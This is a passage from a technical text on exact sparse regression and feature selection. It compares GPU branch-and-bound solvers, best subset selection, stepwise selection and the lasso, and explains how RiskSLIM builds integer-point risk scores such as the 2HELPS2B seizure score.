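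The smallest problem in the table is the hardest. The solver examined 3.76 million groups to prove a model optimal with 500 features, and 3,865 with 16,000. The number of cases equals the number of features in these simulations, and Liu and Lodi attribute the difficulty to having fewer cases. Neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.9, so each true feature has close substitutes. In a linear model, replacing a true feature of weight 1 with its neighbour raises the expected squared error by about 0.19 per case. The total increase grows 32-fold, from 95 with 500 cases to 3,040 with 16,000, while the random variation in such a comparison grows less than sixfold. With few cases, many supports are therefore nearly as good as the best one, and the solver has to split their groups many times before the bounds are high enough to discard them.

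This is a problem for medicine, where a study may have a few hundred patients and dozens of overlapping measurements. There are usually fewer than 500 candidate features, which helps, but developers often turn age or blood pressure into a series of yes-or-no thresholds. Thirty columns with ten thresholds each make 300 strongly correlated features.

Lucas and colleagues built a similar GPU solver for squared loss with L0 and L2 penalties. They counted a problem as solved when the gap fell below 1%, a looser standard than Liu and Lodi's. With 10,000 cases and 100,000 features, it took 257 seconds on average, compared with 1,514 for L0BnB, while MOSEK and Gurobi ran out of memory. The advantage depended on how hard the problem was. These are times for 3,000 cases and 30,000 features, as the number of features that truly affect the outcome increases:

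| True features | GPU solver | L0BnB |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 s | 1.4 s |
| 10 | 102 s | 233 s |
| 15 | 364 s | 3,017 s |
| 20 | 1,481 s | unfinished after 4 hours |

In those tests, the solver processed one group at a time to make the comparison fair. With 100 groups at once, it processed more than 25 times as many per second on the largest problems, and memory use rose by only 62% because all the groups share one copy of the data. But when the noise had twice the variance of the signal, the one-at-a-time version did not finish in four hours, even after examining about 100,000 groups. Noisy outcomes are normal in high-stakes prediction, so a developer can't count on a new solver to complete the proof.

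Faster solvers also make it practical to tune with the exact method. The previous section described a tuning grid that needs 500 solutions and could take 250 hours. At the speeds Liu and Lodi measured on Santander, 18 to 52 seconds per solution, 500 solutions would take about 2.5 to 7.2 hours.

### Choosing a solver

The type of outcome narrows the choice of solver most. For numerical outcomes with up to about 30 features and more cases than features, leaps is enough, although it has no ridge penalty. For larger problems, L0BnB is a sensible first try because it is free, runs on an ordinary computer and is very fast when the signal is strong. A GPU solver is worth the extra effort if L0BnB stalls, which is most likely with noisy data, a light ridge penalty or a model that needs many features. For yes-or-no outcomes, the options are a commercial solver, OKGLM and Liu and Lodi's method. With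 a few dozen features, a commercial solver may well be fast enough, provided the developer gives it the perspective form.

The choice of solver also depends on whether the model has to satisfy other requirements. A hospital might insist that a known risk factor never lowers the score, or that the model use at most one of three similar blood tests. General-purpose solvers accept such rules as extra constraints on the weights or the switches. Specialised solvers are fast because they exploit the exact form of one problem, so adding a rule may mean changing their code. Whole-number points need another method, covered in the section on risk scores.

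A smaller difference is that L0BnB and the solver from Lucas and colleagues take a penalty $\lambda_0$, while OKGLM and Liu and Lodi's method take a budget $k$. The previous section explained when this matters.

Whichever solver they use, developers should start it from a good heuristic model. This gives the solver a low score to beat, so it can discard more groups, and guarantees that the final model is at least as good as the heuristic one.

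### Reading a run that stopped with a gap

If a run reaches its time limit, the solver still returns its best model and a lower bound. The gap limits how much better another model could be, but the solver may already have found the best one, as in the diabetes run.

The solver's log helps distinguish a poor model from a weak bound. If the best objective has not changed for a long time and the bound is slowly rising, the model is probably optimal or close to it. If the best objective is still falling, the run needs more time or a better starting model. Gurobi's 100% gap on Santander means its lower bound was still zero after three hours, so the gap gave no information about the model.

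A percentage gap can mislead in either direction because it depends on the size of the whole objective. In the Medicare group from the opening section, 4.4% of patients had a stroke in a year. A model that gave everyone that risk would have an average logistic loss of 0.180. Suppose a sparse model reduces this to 0.165, ignoring penalties, and the solver stops with a gap of 5%. The loss could still fall by up to 0.008, which is more than half of the reduction achieved so far. When outcomes are rare, comparing the absolute gap with the improvement over a model with no features is more informative. Some formulations also leave a constant out of the objective, which changes the percentage without changing the model. Developers should therefore report the objective and the bound as well as the percentage.

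The absolute gap can also help in deciding whether to continue the search. If it is smaller than the uncertainty in the loss on new cases, continuing to a full proof is unlikely to improve predictions noticeably. It could still change which features the model uses, since two models with nearly equal objectives can use quite different features. This matters if people will read the selected features as reasons. A later section explains how to collect these near-optimal models.

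When the gap is too large, the easiest remedies are to switch from the big-M form to the perspective form, apply screening, and tighten $M$ to a provably safe limit. After that, the developer can remove candidate features that nobody would want in the final model, such as near-duplicates or measurements that are hard to obtain. Removing them changes the problem, but the change is easy to explain to the people who will use the score.

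## Whether exact selection beats stepwise selection and the lasso

An exact solver could beat a heuristic by reaching a lower value of the objective, finding more of the features that truly affect the outcome, or predicting new cases more accurately. A solver that runs to completion always does at least as well on the objective, because it has proved that no model has a lower value. It may still not find more of the true features or predict better, because the objective measures fit to the data used to build the model, including its noise.

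### How the heuristics choose

Forward stepwise selection never removes a feature it has added, so a bad early choice stays in the model. This happens in the three-feature example from the previous section, where it picks $x_3$ first.

The lasso solves an easy convex problem. A large $\lambda_1$ keeps every feature out, and features enter as it falls.

The relaxed lasso tries to undo the shrinkage. It keeps the features that the lasso selected, refits them by least squares, and averages the two sets of weights:

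$$\beta = \gamma\,\beta^{\text{lasso}} + (1-\gamma)\,\beta^{\text{LS}}, \qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

In the earlier table of penalties, a lasso with $\lambda_1=1$ turned correlations of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 into weights of 2, 0.5 and 0. Refitting restores the first two weights to 3 and 1.5, and $\gamma=0.5$ gives weights halfway between the lasso and refitted values, 2.5 and 1.

Local search works on the L0 objective itself. L0Learn, a free package from Dedieu and colleagues, first runs coordinate descent, the one-weight-at-a-time method described with the penalties. It then tries swapping one feature for another and keeps any swap that lowers the objective. For each feature removed, it tests only the most promising replacements. Testing about 5% of the candidates often leads to the same model as testing all of them.

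*Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) made this search two to five times faster, partly by first trying to replace the features with the fewest failed swaps so far. Another package, abess, ranks the features in the model by their contribution to the loss and tries to replace only the least important.

Dedieu and colleagues prove that these methods can be ordered by where they can stop. A method with fewer stopping points has fewer bad models to get stuck at. Iterative hard thresholding, a simpler heuristic that updates all the weights at once and sets the small ones to zero, can stop at every model where coordinate descent can, and at others too. Swap search has fewer stopping points than coordinate descent, and an exact solver stops only at the best models.

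The three-feature example shows how coordinate descent can miss the best model. The loss is half the squared error, with penalty weights $\lambda_0=0.1$ and $\lambda_2=0.05$. If coordinate descent updates $x_1$ first, it gives weights to $x_1$ and $x_2$, leaves out $x_3$, and reaches the best model, with an objective of 0.291. If it starts with $x_3$, the feature most correlated with the outcome, neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ then passes the threshold for entry, so it stops at $x_3$ alone, with an objective of 0.445.

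Single swaps don't help here. Replacing $x_3$ with $x_1$ raises the objective to 0.645, and adding $x_1$ raises it to 0.468. The search has to replace one feature with two at once. L0Learn's method allows this in principle, but it takes longer. With a budget of two features and no penalties, though, one swap turns the stepwise pair into the right one.

Such traps seem fairly uncommon in practice. Dedieu and colleagues report that single swaps can reach the global optimum even on some hard problems with highly correlated features. Mazumder and colleagues found that their heuristic's solutions were often close to the solver's, at least near the best penalty settings.

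### Why the lasso can't return the right pair

The lasso fails on the three-feature example for a different reason, which no better search would fix. Call the inner product of a feature with the model's errors its leftover correlation. With half the squared error as the loss, a lasso solution must satisfy two conditions:

- a feature in the model has a leftover correlation of exactly $\lambda_1$, with the same sign as its weight;
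- a feature outside the model has a leftover correlation of at most $\lambda_1$ in absolute value.

If an outside feature had more than $\lambda_1$, giving it a small weight would lower the loss by more than the penalty rose.

Now suppose that the lasso used $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone. The first condition makes both weights $1-\lambda_1$, so the errors on the three cases are $(\lambda_1, \lambda_1, 0)$. The leftover correlation of $x_3=(0.6, 0.6, 0.529)$ is then

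$$0.6\lambda_1 + 0.6\lambda_1 = 1.2\lambda_1,$$

which is above the allowed $\lambda_1$. No positive penalty gives the right pair alone. Between $\lambda_1=1.2$ and $\lambda_1=0.7$ the lasso uses only $x_3$, and below 0.7 it uses all three features. At $\lambda_1=0.1$ the weights are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. The unwanted weight shrinks along with the penalty but reaches zero only when the penalty does.

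The example violates a condition called mutual incoherence. Take a feature $j$ outside the true support $S$, regress it on the true features, and call the coefficients $a_{jl}$. The condition requires

$$\sum_{l\in S}|a_{jl}| < 1 \quad\text{for every } j \text{ outside } S.$$

Here the sum is $0.6+0.6=1.2$. When the condition fails, the lasso may still succeed, depending on the signs of the true weights. If the outcome were $x_1-x_2$, the two contributions to $x_3$'s leftover correlation would cancel and the lasso could leave $x_3$ out.

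The correlations don't need to be large. In *Sparse regression*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2019) tested a larger version of the same design, with 100 true features and one decoy. The decoy's correlation with each true feature was 0.055, too small to stand out in a correlation table, but the 100 correlations sum to 5.5. More data can't fix this, because the condition depends on how the features are related, not on the number of cases. In their tests, the share of true features that the lasso-type method found levelled off below 100%, even when they gave it the number of features to select.

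The relaxed lasso has the same problem. Refitting can change the weight of $x_3$, but if the data contain any noise, the weight will almost never be exactly zero.

### A dispute about noise

In 2015, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder showed that best subset selection was practical for hundreds of features. In their simulations, it consistently predicted better than stepwise selection and the lasso. This result surprised the statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Ryan Tibshirani, who reran and extended the simulations in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017).

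They focused on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise. It determines the largest share of variance that any model can explain:

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a perfect model would explain half the variance, and at 0.25 it would explain a fifth. A fitted model explains less. In one simulation with 200 cases and 100 features, the lasso explained about 45% of the variance at a ratio of 1 and about 10% at 0.25.

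The 2015 simulations used signal-to-noise ratios from about 2 to 10, so a perfect model would have explained between 67% and 91% of the variance. Hastie and colleagues considered this unrealistic. In their experience, 20% is more typical of noisy observational data, 50% is rare, and 86% is "unheard of". The last claim is a little too strong, since the regression on city crime data in the opening section had an $R^2$ of 0.84. But city crime rates average over many people, and most high-stakes models predict what will happen to one person.

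The ratio can be tiny when predicting outcomes for individuals. Suppose half of a group of patients have a yearly stroke risk of 2% and the other half have 7%. A model that predicted every patient's exact risk would explain only 1.5% of the variance in who has a stroke, a ratio of about 0.015.

Hastie and colleagues tried ten signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6 in four designs, with three levels of correlation between neighbouring features and four patterns of true weights. They tuned every method on a separate validation set as large as the training set. The last column below shows the ratio at which best subset selection began to predict better than the lasso. In the first two rows, this is for a design with moderate correlation (0.35) and equal true weights.

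| Cases | Features | True features | Best subset beats the lasso above a ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1.22 (55% of variance) |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 0.42 (30% of variance) |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | often no ratio up to 6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | often no ratio up to 6 |

The lasso did better than best subset selection in noisy data but worse in clean data. The signal-to-noise ratio at which best subset selection overtook the lasso usually rose as the features became more correlated. That ratio was lower in the second design, probably because it has 100 cases for each true feature instead of 20, which makes the true features easier to identify.

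The lasso's advantage on noisy data comes from shrinkage. As the section on penalties showed, the best five of 100 useless, uncorrelated features fit as much noise as about 27 features fixed in advance. A lasso that selects an average of five features fits only as much noise as five fixed ones, because shrinkage offsets the effect of the search. The lasso therefore makes a different trade-off between bias and variance, which is sometimes a better one, so Hastie and colleagues object to treating it as merely an easily computed substitute for best subset selection when data are noisy.

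Their other main finding was that stepwise selection predicted about as well as best subset selection throughout. Stepwise selection had done badly in the 2015 study, but Mazumder told them that study had chosen the number of stepwise features by AIC, which tends to keep worthless features, rather than with validation data. Much of the apparent advantage of exact selection over stepwise selection therefore came from how the researchers tuned the two methods.

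However, the solver in the 2017 study was often not exact either. Hastie and colleagues gave Gurobi three minutes for each number of features, while the earlier study had allowed 15 minutes for problems with 100 features and 66 minutes for the largest. With 500 cases and 100 features, Gurobi proved about 18 of every 50 models optimal. With 1,000 features, it proved fewer than two, and one of those was the trivial one-feature model. The comparison for 100 features is still fairly convincing, because Mazumder said the solver had often found the best model within the time limit and lacked only the proof. For 1,000 features, these results don't show how the true best subset would have performed.

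The relaxed lasso did best overall, matching or beating the other methods in nearly every setting. Its shrinkage was tuned on validation data, so it could keep the shrinkage when the data were noisy and remove it when they were clean. The methods differed only modestly in variance explained, and Hastie and colleagues concluded that it makes sense to prefer methods that are easy to compute.

### Best subset selection with shrinkage

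Because plain best subset selection overfits noisy data, Mazumder and colleagues combined a limit of $k$ features with an L1 or L2 penalty. They simulated datasets of 50 cases with 100 features and of 100 cases with 1,000 features, in which seven features affected the outcome with equal weight. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, plain best subset selection predicted worse than the lasso or ridge regression, and the models selected by validation had fewer than seven features. With the penalty, it predicted about as well as the better of the lasso and ridge, and used far fewer features than the lasso. At higher ratios, the penalised method behaved like plain best subset selection.

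The difference in model size can be large. In a smaller simulation with five true features, the best lasso models used between 11 and 20 on average. On the leukaemia data described earlier, the best lasso used about 30 features, while the best budgeted model with an L1 penalty used eight. The lasso keeps the extra features because a penalty strong enough to remove them would also shrink the useful weights too much. On a form that a nurse fills in by hand, cutting 30 lines to eight helps more than slightly lowering the error.

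Mazumder and colleagues did not test the relaxed lasso because the 2017 paper appeared while they were finishing their own. They argued that the relaxed lasso controls the number of features only indirectly, and that it uses the features the lasso selects, so it shares the lasso's weaknesses in selection. Both points are right, but neither shows that the relaxed lasso predicts worse.

### Finding the true features

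Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys evaluated the features selected as well as the predictions. They simulated data with 10 to 100 true features among 2,000 to 20,000, at signal-to-noise ratios of 6, 1 and 0.05. They compared their exact method, which included a ridge penalty, with the elastic net (the lasso plus a ridge penalty), MCP and SCAD. MCP and SCAD are penalties that resemble the lasso for small weights but level off for large ones, so they don't shrink large weights.

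When validation set the number of features for each method, every method found nearly all the true features given enough cases, and the elastic net needed the fewest. But about 80% of the features the elastic net selected were false, at every level of noise. For the exact method, the false share fell to zero in the cleanest data and to about 30% in the noisiest. MCP and SCAD were in between, at about 15% in clean data and 50% in noisy data.

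Part of this advantage comes from choosing shorter models. When Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys compared methods across a range of model sizes, the exact method and MCP did best when correlation between features was low. With heavy noise and high correlation, the elastic net and SCAD found more true features for a given number of false ones. An exact solver can't identify the true features if the wrong ones fit the data better.

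The explicit budget and the ridge penalty probably explain more of the improvement than the proof of optimality does. The solver had a limit of 60 seconds, so it did not always prove optimality. A heuristic that solved a relaxation of the same problem and kept the $k$ best features had similarly low false shares.

These tests also left out stepwise selection, and Hastie and colleagues measured only how well each method predicted and how many features it used. Neither study shows whether exact selection finds the true features more often than well-tuned stepwise selection does. Someone who treats the selected features as reasons would want to know this.

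Methods that selected variables more accurately did not always predict better. In one test, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys took real gene measurements from 1,145 lung cancer patients and simulated an outcome from 50 of the genes. The methods differed clearly in how many of those 50 genes they selected and how many irrelevant ones they included, but not significantly in how well they predicted. When genes are correlated, a model can use an irrelevant gene in place of a relevant one and predict almost as well.

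### Yes-or-no outcomes

Dedieu and colleagues compared L0Learn with other heuristics on logistic regression. They did not use their exact solver, so the results concern the L0 objective and not the certificate. In the first set of tests, 25 of 1,000 features were true, and the number of cases ranged from 100 to 1,000. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring features, swap search had the best AUC and the best recovery of true features at every sample size, while the lasso sometimes selected more than 100 features. With a correlation of 0.5, swaps added little to coordinate descent, which found the right features once there were about 500 cases.

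They then ran two larger tests with 1,000 cases and almost no noise. Every method had an AUC of about 1 in both, but the selected features differed enormously:

| Method | 30 true among 50,000, uncorrelated: selected (false) | 20 true among 100,000, correlation 0.3: selected (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap search, L0 and L2 | 30 (0) | 14.6 (11.5) |
| Coordinate descent, L0 and L2 | 30 (0) | 26.2 (21.6) |
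| MCP | 30 (0) | 91.5 (80.1) |
| Lasso | 647 (617) | 257 (242) |

In the first test, the L0 methods and MCP selected features perfectly, while the lasso selected 617 false features along with the true ones. The second test supports L0 less than it appears to. Subtracting the false features from each list leaves about three of the 20 true ones for swap search and 15 for the lasso. Swap search's list was much shorter, but most of it was wrong. Although its model had a nearly perfect AUC, it would badly mislead a judge or doctor who used it to understand what drives the outcome.

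On three real datasets, L0Learn matched or beat the lasso's AUC with fewer features. It needed fewer than 10 features to recognise documents about corporate takeovers with an AUC of 0.98, while the lasso needed about 40. For drug compounds, both reached 0.90, L0Learn with about 100 features and the lasso with about 160. On a cancer dataset, L0Learn's best AUC was 0.90 and the lasso's was 0.84. That difference is weak evidence, because the test set had only 40 cases, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.05. The figures are also the highest points on test-set curves, which favours the method with more settings to try.

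Liu and colleagues tested data closer to high-stakes decisions, including COMPAS records and Dutch data on reoffending. Their swap search and L0Learn had nearly identical accuracy and AUC, and both did better than the lasso and MCP. On credit data from the FICO competition, they split each measurement into a series of yes-or-no thresholds, giving 1,917 features for about 10,000 applicants. Their method took under five seconds to produce a model with 19 of these features and an AUC close to 0.8, about the same as the best black box. This way of preparing data is common, and because neighbouring thresholds are highly correlated, the lasso tends to struggle with it and swaps help.

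For an actual comparison with an exact formulation, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys used the real tumour types of the lung cancer patients, with 14,858 genes as candidates. These are medians over ten splits of the training data:

| Method | Genes used | AUC on 171 test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formulation, 180-second limit | 87.5 | 0.980 |
| Relaxation heuristic | 65 | 0.982 |
| Lasso | 114 | 0.981 |
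| Elastic net | 398.5 | 0.981 |
| MCP | 39 | 0.974 |
| SCAD | 79.5 | 0.975 |

With 171 patients, an AUC near 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.01, which is larger than any difference in the table. The number of genes varied tenfold, and the heuristic's model used fewer genes than the exact formulation's, with no visible loss in AUC.

All these comparisons predate the GPU solvers of 2026, which could now prove optimality on many problems of this size, though probably not on the noisiest ones. Researchers could then measure the value of the L0 objective separately from the value of solving it exactly.

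### What the error rates predict

Theory gives exact selection a modest advantage. Suppose that $k$ features are truly relevant and that no small group of features is close to redundant. Dedieu and colleagues prove that the best model with $k$ features, subject to a limit on the size of its weights, has a squared error in its weights of order

$$\frac{k}{n}\log\frac{p}{k}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{k}{n}\log p$$

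in earlier bounds for L1 methods. Both formulas say that the error doubles if the number of relevant features doubles (roughly, in the first case) and halves if the number of cases doubles. Adding irrelevant candidates costs little, because $p$ appears only inside a logarithm. With 10 relevant features among 1,000, the logarithms are 4.6 and 6.9, so the L1 bound is 1.5 times as large. These are upper limits with unspecified constants, so the real errors could easily have a different ratio.

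The bounds are also consistent with the conflicting results on noise. Mazumder and colleagues note that the usual bound for plain best subset selection depends on the noise and the number of features, and doesn't shrink when the true weights are small. They prove that adding an L1 penalty gives a bound proportional to the total size of the true weights, which is lower than the usual bound when those weights are small. The bound with the penalty also doesn't increase if the developer sets the budget too high, while the bound for plain best subset selection grows almost in proportion to the budget.

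### When a heuristic is enough

A developer who mainly needs good predictions can usually rely on a heuristic. The relaxed lasso is a sensible choice if the number of features is flexible, and swap search with a ridge penalty is better if the model must use few features. Stepwise selection, tuned on validation data, is a respectable baseline. An exact solver is more useful when the features overlap heavily and people will treat the selected ones as reasons for a decision, or when someone needs to know whether a five-feature limit is itself causing poor predictions.

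Even then, the solver may only have to check a heuristic's answer. In the three-feature example with penalties, the lower bound before any branching was 0.259. A developer whose search stopped at $x_3$ alone, with an objective of 0.445, would see a gap of 42% and have good reason to keep looking. A small gap proves that the heuristic did well. If the gap is large, the developer has to branch to find out whether a better model exists or the bound is just weak, since even the best model in this example had a gap of 11%.

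With a substantial ridge penalty, the perspective relaxation can come very close to the optimum, as it did in Deza and Atamtürk's simulations, so branching may be unnecessary. A developer with similar data can find a model by swap search, then solve the convex relaxation once to show that the model's objective value is within a fraction of a percent of the optimum.

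## Building risk scores with whole-number points

The exact solvers described so far return weights such as 0.909, which are hard to add up at a bedside. Hospitals, courts and lenders usually want whole-number points between about −5 and 5, so that staff can total them in their heads. Small whole numbers also leave only a few possible totals, which makes it easier to compare cut-offs for treatment. People can sometimes put a cut-off into words. In one of the seizure scores below, a total of 2 or more means that a brain recording shows at least one of three patterns.

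### What rounding does to a model

Developers usually get points by fitting a logistic regression, multiplying the weights by a constant and rounding them. Suppose the fitted model has an intercept of −3 and four yes-or-no features, A to D, with weights of 1.6, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.4. Plain rounding gives 2, 1, 0 and 0, so C and D disappear. To prevent this, a developer can first multiply everything by 3.125, which makes the largest weight 5. The points are then 5, 3, 1 and 1, with an intercept of −9. A third habit, which goes back to the 1928 parole model, is to give every feature one point. These are the predicted risks if the logistic link converts each total directly:

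| Patient has | Fitted model | Rounded | Rescaled and rounded | One point each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| C and D | 10.4% | 4.7% | 0.09% | 26.9% |
| A | 19.8% | 26.9% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| All four | 58.7% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

A patient with C and D has more than twice the risk of a patient with neither, but plain rounding gives them the same risk. Giving C and D one point each wrongly ranks that patient above the patient with A. Rescaling keeps the correct order but makes the risks far too extreme.

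The rescaled score is easy to repair, though. Dividing each total by 3.125 before applying the logistic link gives risks of 5.3%, 9.6%, 21.8% and 57.9%, all close to the fitted model's. Ustun and Rudin tried a similar repair called Platt scaling, which fits a new slope and intercept to the finished score. It improved calibration but couldn't restore deleted features or fix scores where a higher total went with a lower observed risk.

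### The RiskSLIM problem

RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's method, chooses the features and the points together:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \lambda_0\|\beta\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta_j\in\{-5,-4,\dots,5\},$$

with a whole-number intercept that can be much larger. To get the best score with at most $k$ features, the developer adds that limit and sets $\lambda_0$ to something tiny, such as 0.000001. There are about 419 billion ways to pick five features out of 57 and give each a non-zero number of points, even before choosing the intercept.

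The problem has no ridge penalty, but the limit of 5 stops weights from growing without bound when a feature separates the classes perfectly. The limit also acts as the bound $M$, and it can't be wrong here because the developer wants points no larger than 5.

Extra requirements become constraints on the points or on the on-off switches $z_j$:

- A known risk factor must not lower the score: $\beta_j \ge 0$.
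- The score may use "male" or "female" but not both: $z_{\text{male}} + z_{\text{female}} \le 1$.
- The score may use at most three age thresholds: the switches for all age thresholds add up to at most 3.
- If the score uses "male", it must also use hypertension or a high body mass index: $z_{\text{male}} \le z_{\text{hyp}} + z_{\text{bmi}}$.

RiskSLIM's points have a fixed size, a drawback that rescaled rounding avoids. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. When all features are yes-or-no, the only risks the model can predict between 4% and 96%, on any dataset, are 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9%, 50%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A CHADS2 point adds only about 0.4 to the log-odds, so RiskSLIM would have to either ignore such a risk factor or overstate its effect on the log-odds by a factor of 2.5. A developer can get around this by coding "yes" as 0.4 instead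 of 1 and scaling the intercept in the same way.

### Why ordinary cutting planes stall

A search through billions of scores would take too long if it computed the loss on every case for each score. Cutting-plane algorithms instead approximate the loss by the highest of several tangents, which is faster to compute. Because the loss is convex, it never falls below any of its tangents, so the approximation never exceeds the true loss. It gets closer as the algorithm adds tangents.

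Take a single feature, coded +1 or −1, that agrees with the outcome in 80% of cases, and a whole-number weight $w$ from −5 to 5. Without an intercept or a penalty, the average loss is

$$0.8\log(1+e^{-w}) + 0.2\log(1+e^{w}).$$

The tangent at $w=0$ has a height of 0.693 and a slope of −0.3. The algorithm then repeatedly finds the weight where the approximation is lowest and adds the tangent at that weight.

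| Round | Weight chosen | Lowest value of the approximation | True loss at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.807 | 1.007 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.393 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.444 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

The third column is a lower bound on the best possible loss. In the fourth round it equals the true loss at $w=1$, which proves that 1 is the best whole number.

With many features, finding the lowest point of the approximation means solving a mixed-integer program. The algorithm has to solve it to proven optimality in every round, or its lower bound might be false. Each new tangent makes the next program harder. On a simulated dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, Ustun and Rudin's ordinary version of the algorithm stalled in round 86, and its best score after six hours was still poor.

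Their lattice cutting-plane algorithm runs one branch-and-bound search and adds tangents along the way:

1. Pick a region, meaning a range of allowed points for each feature. The first region allows everything.
2. Minimise the approximation plus the penalty over the region, allowing fractions. This is a linear program, which is quick to solve, and its optimum is a valid lower bound for the region.
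3. If the bound is no better than the best score found so far, discard the region.
4. If a feature gets a fractional number of points, such as 2.4, split the region into one where it gets at most 2 and one where it gets at least 3.
5. If all the points are whole numbers, compute the true loss, keep the score if it is the best so far, and add the tangent there. The new tangent improves the approximation in every region.

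The lowest bound among the remaining regions is a lower bound for the whole problem, so the search can stop at any time and still report a valid optimality gap. On the dataset where the ordinary version stalled, this algorithm came within 10% of the best objective in 9 minutes and found the best score in 234 minutes. The solver uses the data only to compute the loss and its tangents, so for a given number of features, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cases.

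Ustun and Rudin also added two heuristics that find good scores early. Sequential rounding tries rounding each fractional weight up and down, makes the change that gives the lowest objective, and repeats this until every weight is whole. Polishing then changes the points of one feature at a time until no such change lowers the objective. Unlike plain rounding, both methods take the loss into account, so a weight of 0.45 can become one point if dropping the feature would increase the loss more.

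### How much better the points are

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with rounding on six public datasets, which had between 961 and 41,188 cases and between 14 and 113 features. They limited the scores to between 2 and 10 features, with points from −5 to 5, and gave the solver 20 minutes on one processor for each score. The rounding methods started from the best of 1,100 models fitted with the lasso, ridge or a mixture of the two. A stronger heuristic rounded and polished all 1,100 models and kept the best score. The table gives the average calibration error and AUC on held-out data for scores with at most five features:

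| Predicting | Rounded | Rescaled and rounded | One point each | Best of 1,100, polished | RiskSLIM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 10.5%, 0.787 | 19.5%, 0.813 | 25.4%, 0.814 | 3.1%, 0.854 | 2.6%, 0.854 | 9.7% |
| Breast cancer | 10.5%, 0.832 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 8.5%, 0.842 | 7.1%, 0.841 | 5.0%, 0.843 | 0% |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 22.1%, 0.890 | 8.0%, 0.951 | 19.9%, 0.969 | 4.6%, 0.986 | 1.8%, 0.989 | 0% |
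| Rearrest | 7.3%, 0.555 | 24.2%, 0.692 | 21.8%, 0.698 | 1.4%, 0.676 | 2.4%, 0.699 | 3.9% |
| Spam | 15.0%, 0.620 | 29.5%, 0.875 | 33.4%, 0.861 | 16.3%, 0.913 | 11.7%, 0.928 | 27.8% |
| Bank marketing | 2.6%, 0.574 | 11.2%, 0.700 | 6.2%, 0.715 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 3.5% |

Plain rounding did worst at ranking because it deleted features. On the full rearrest and spam data it left one feature, and on the bank marketing data it left none. The bank marketing score therefore gave every customer the same risk of 11.9%, and its calibration error was low because the true average was 11.3%.

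The other two rounding methods ranked cases better but had large calibration errors. Judging them on those errors is partly unfair, because a hospital would normally attach a table of observed risks to the points, as Gage and colleagues did for CHADS2, and that would remove much of the error. A court that only wanted to rank people by their risk of rearrest would lose almost no ranking accuracy by giving each feature one point.

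RiskSLIM clearly improved on the usual practice but had a much smaller advantage over the polished heuristic. RiskSLIM and the heuristic had equal AUCs on two datasets, and their AUCs differed by at most 0.023 on the others. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from accounting for the loss while rounding and from rounding many models instead of one, with a smaller part coming from the exact search.

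The solver also proved optimality on only two of the six datasets. On the income data, the polished heuristic had a slightly lower loss than RiskSLIM (0.383 against 0.385), so the solver had not found the best score within its time limit. According to Ustun and Rudin, proofs take longer when features are highly correlated or take many values, like the word frequencies in the spam data. The mushroom data were easy because a few features separate the classes almost perfectly.

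### A score for seizures

Doctors use continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to monitor some patients with brain injuries. Neurologists use particular patterns in the recording to judge whether a patient is likely to have a seizure. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for seizure risk, using 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals and 87 candidate features. In 12.5% of cases, the patient had a seizure in the next 24 hours.

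The doctors wanted calibrated risks, because they would choose treatments by them. They also wanted at most six features, and no known risk factor was allowed to lower the score. RiskSLIM produced this one, called 2HELPS2B after its contents:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| Periodic discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
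| Patterns with superimposed fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

In cross-validation it had a calibration error of 2.7% and an AUC of 0.819.

The doctors then asked whether a simpler score could do nearly as well, since some of these features might require them to check many patterns. The new version could use at most four features. It could include features for specific patterns or for "any pattern", but not both. It could use a pattern's frequency as a number or as up to two thresholds, but not both. These rules added 20 constraints, and the solver still proved its answer optimal within 20 minutes.

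| Method | Features | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM, all rules | 4 | 2.5% | 0.801 |
| Best-calibrated heuristic score, all rules | 3 | 2.8% | 0.745 |
| RiskSLIM, one more feature | 5 | 3.4% | 0.816 |
| Logistic regression, no rules | 29 | 2.6% | 0.844 |

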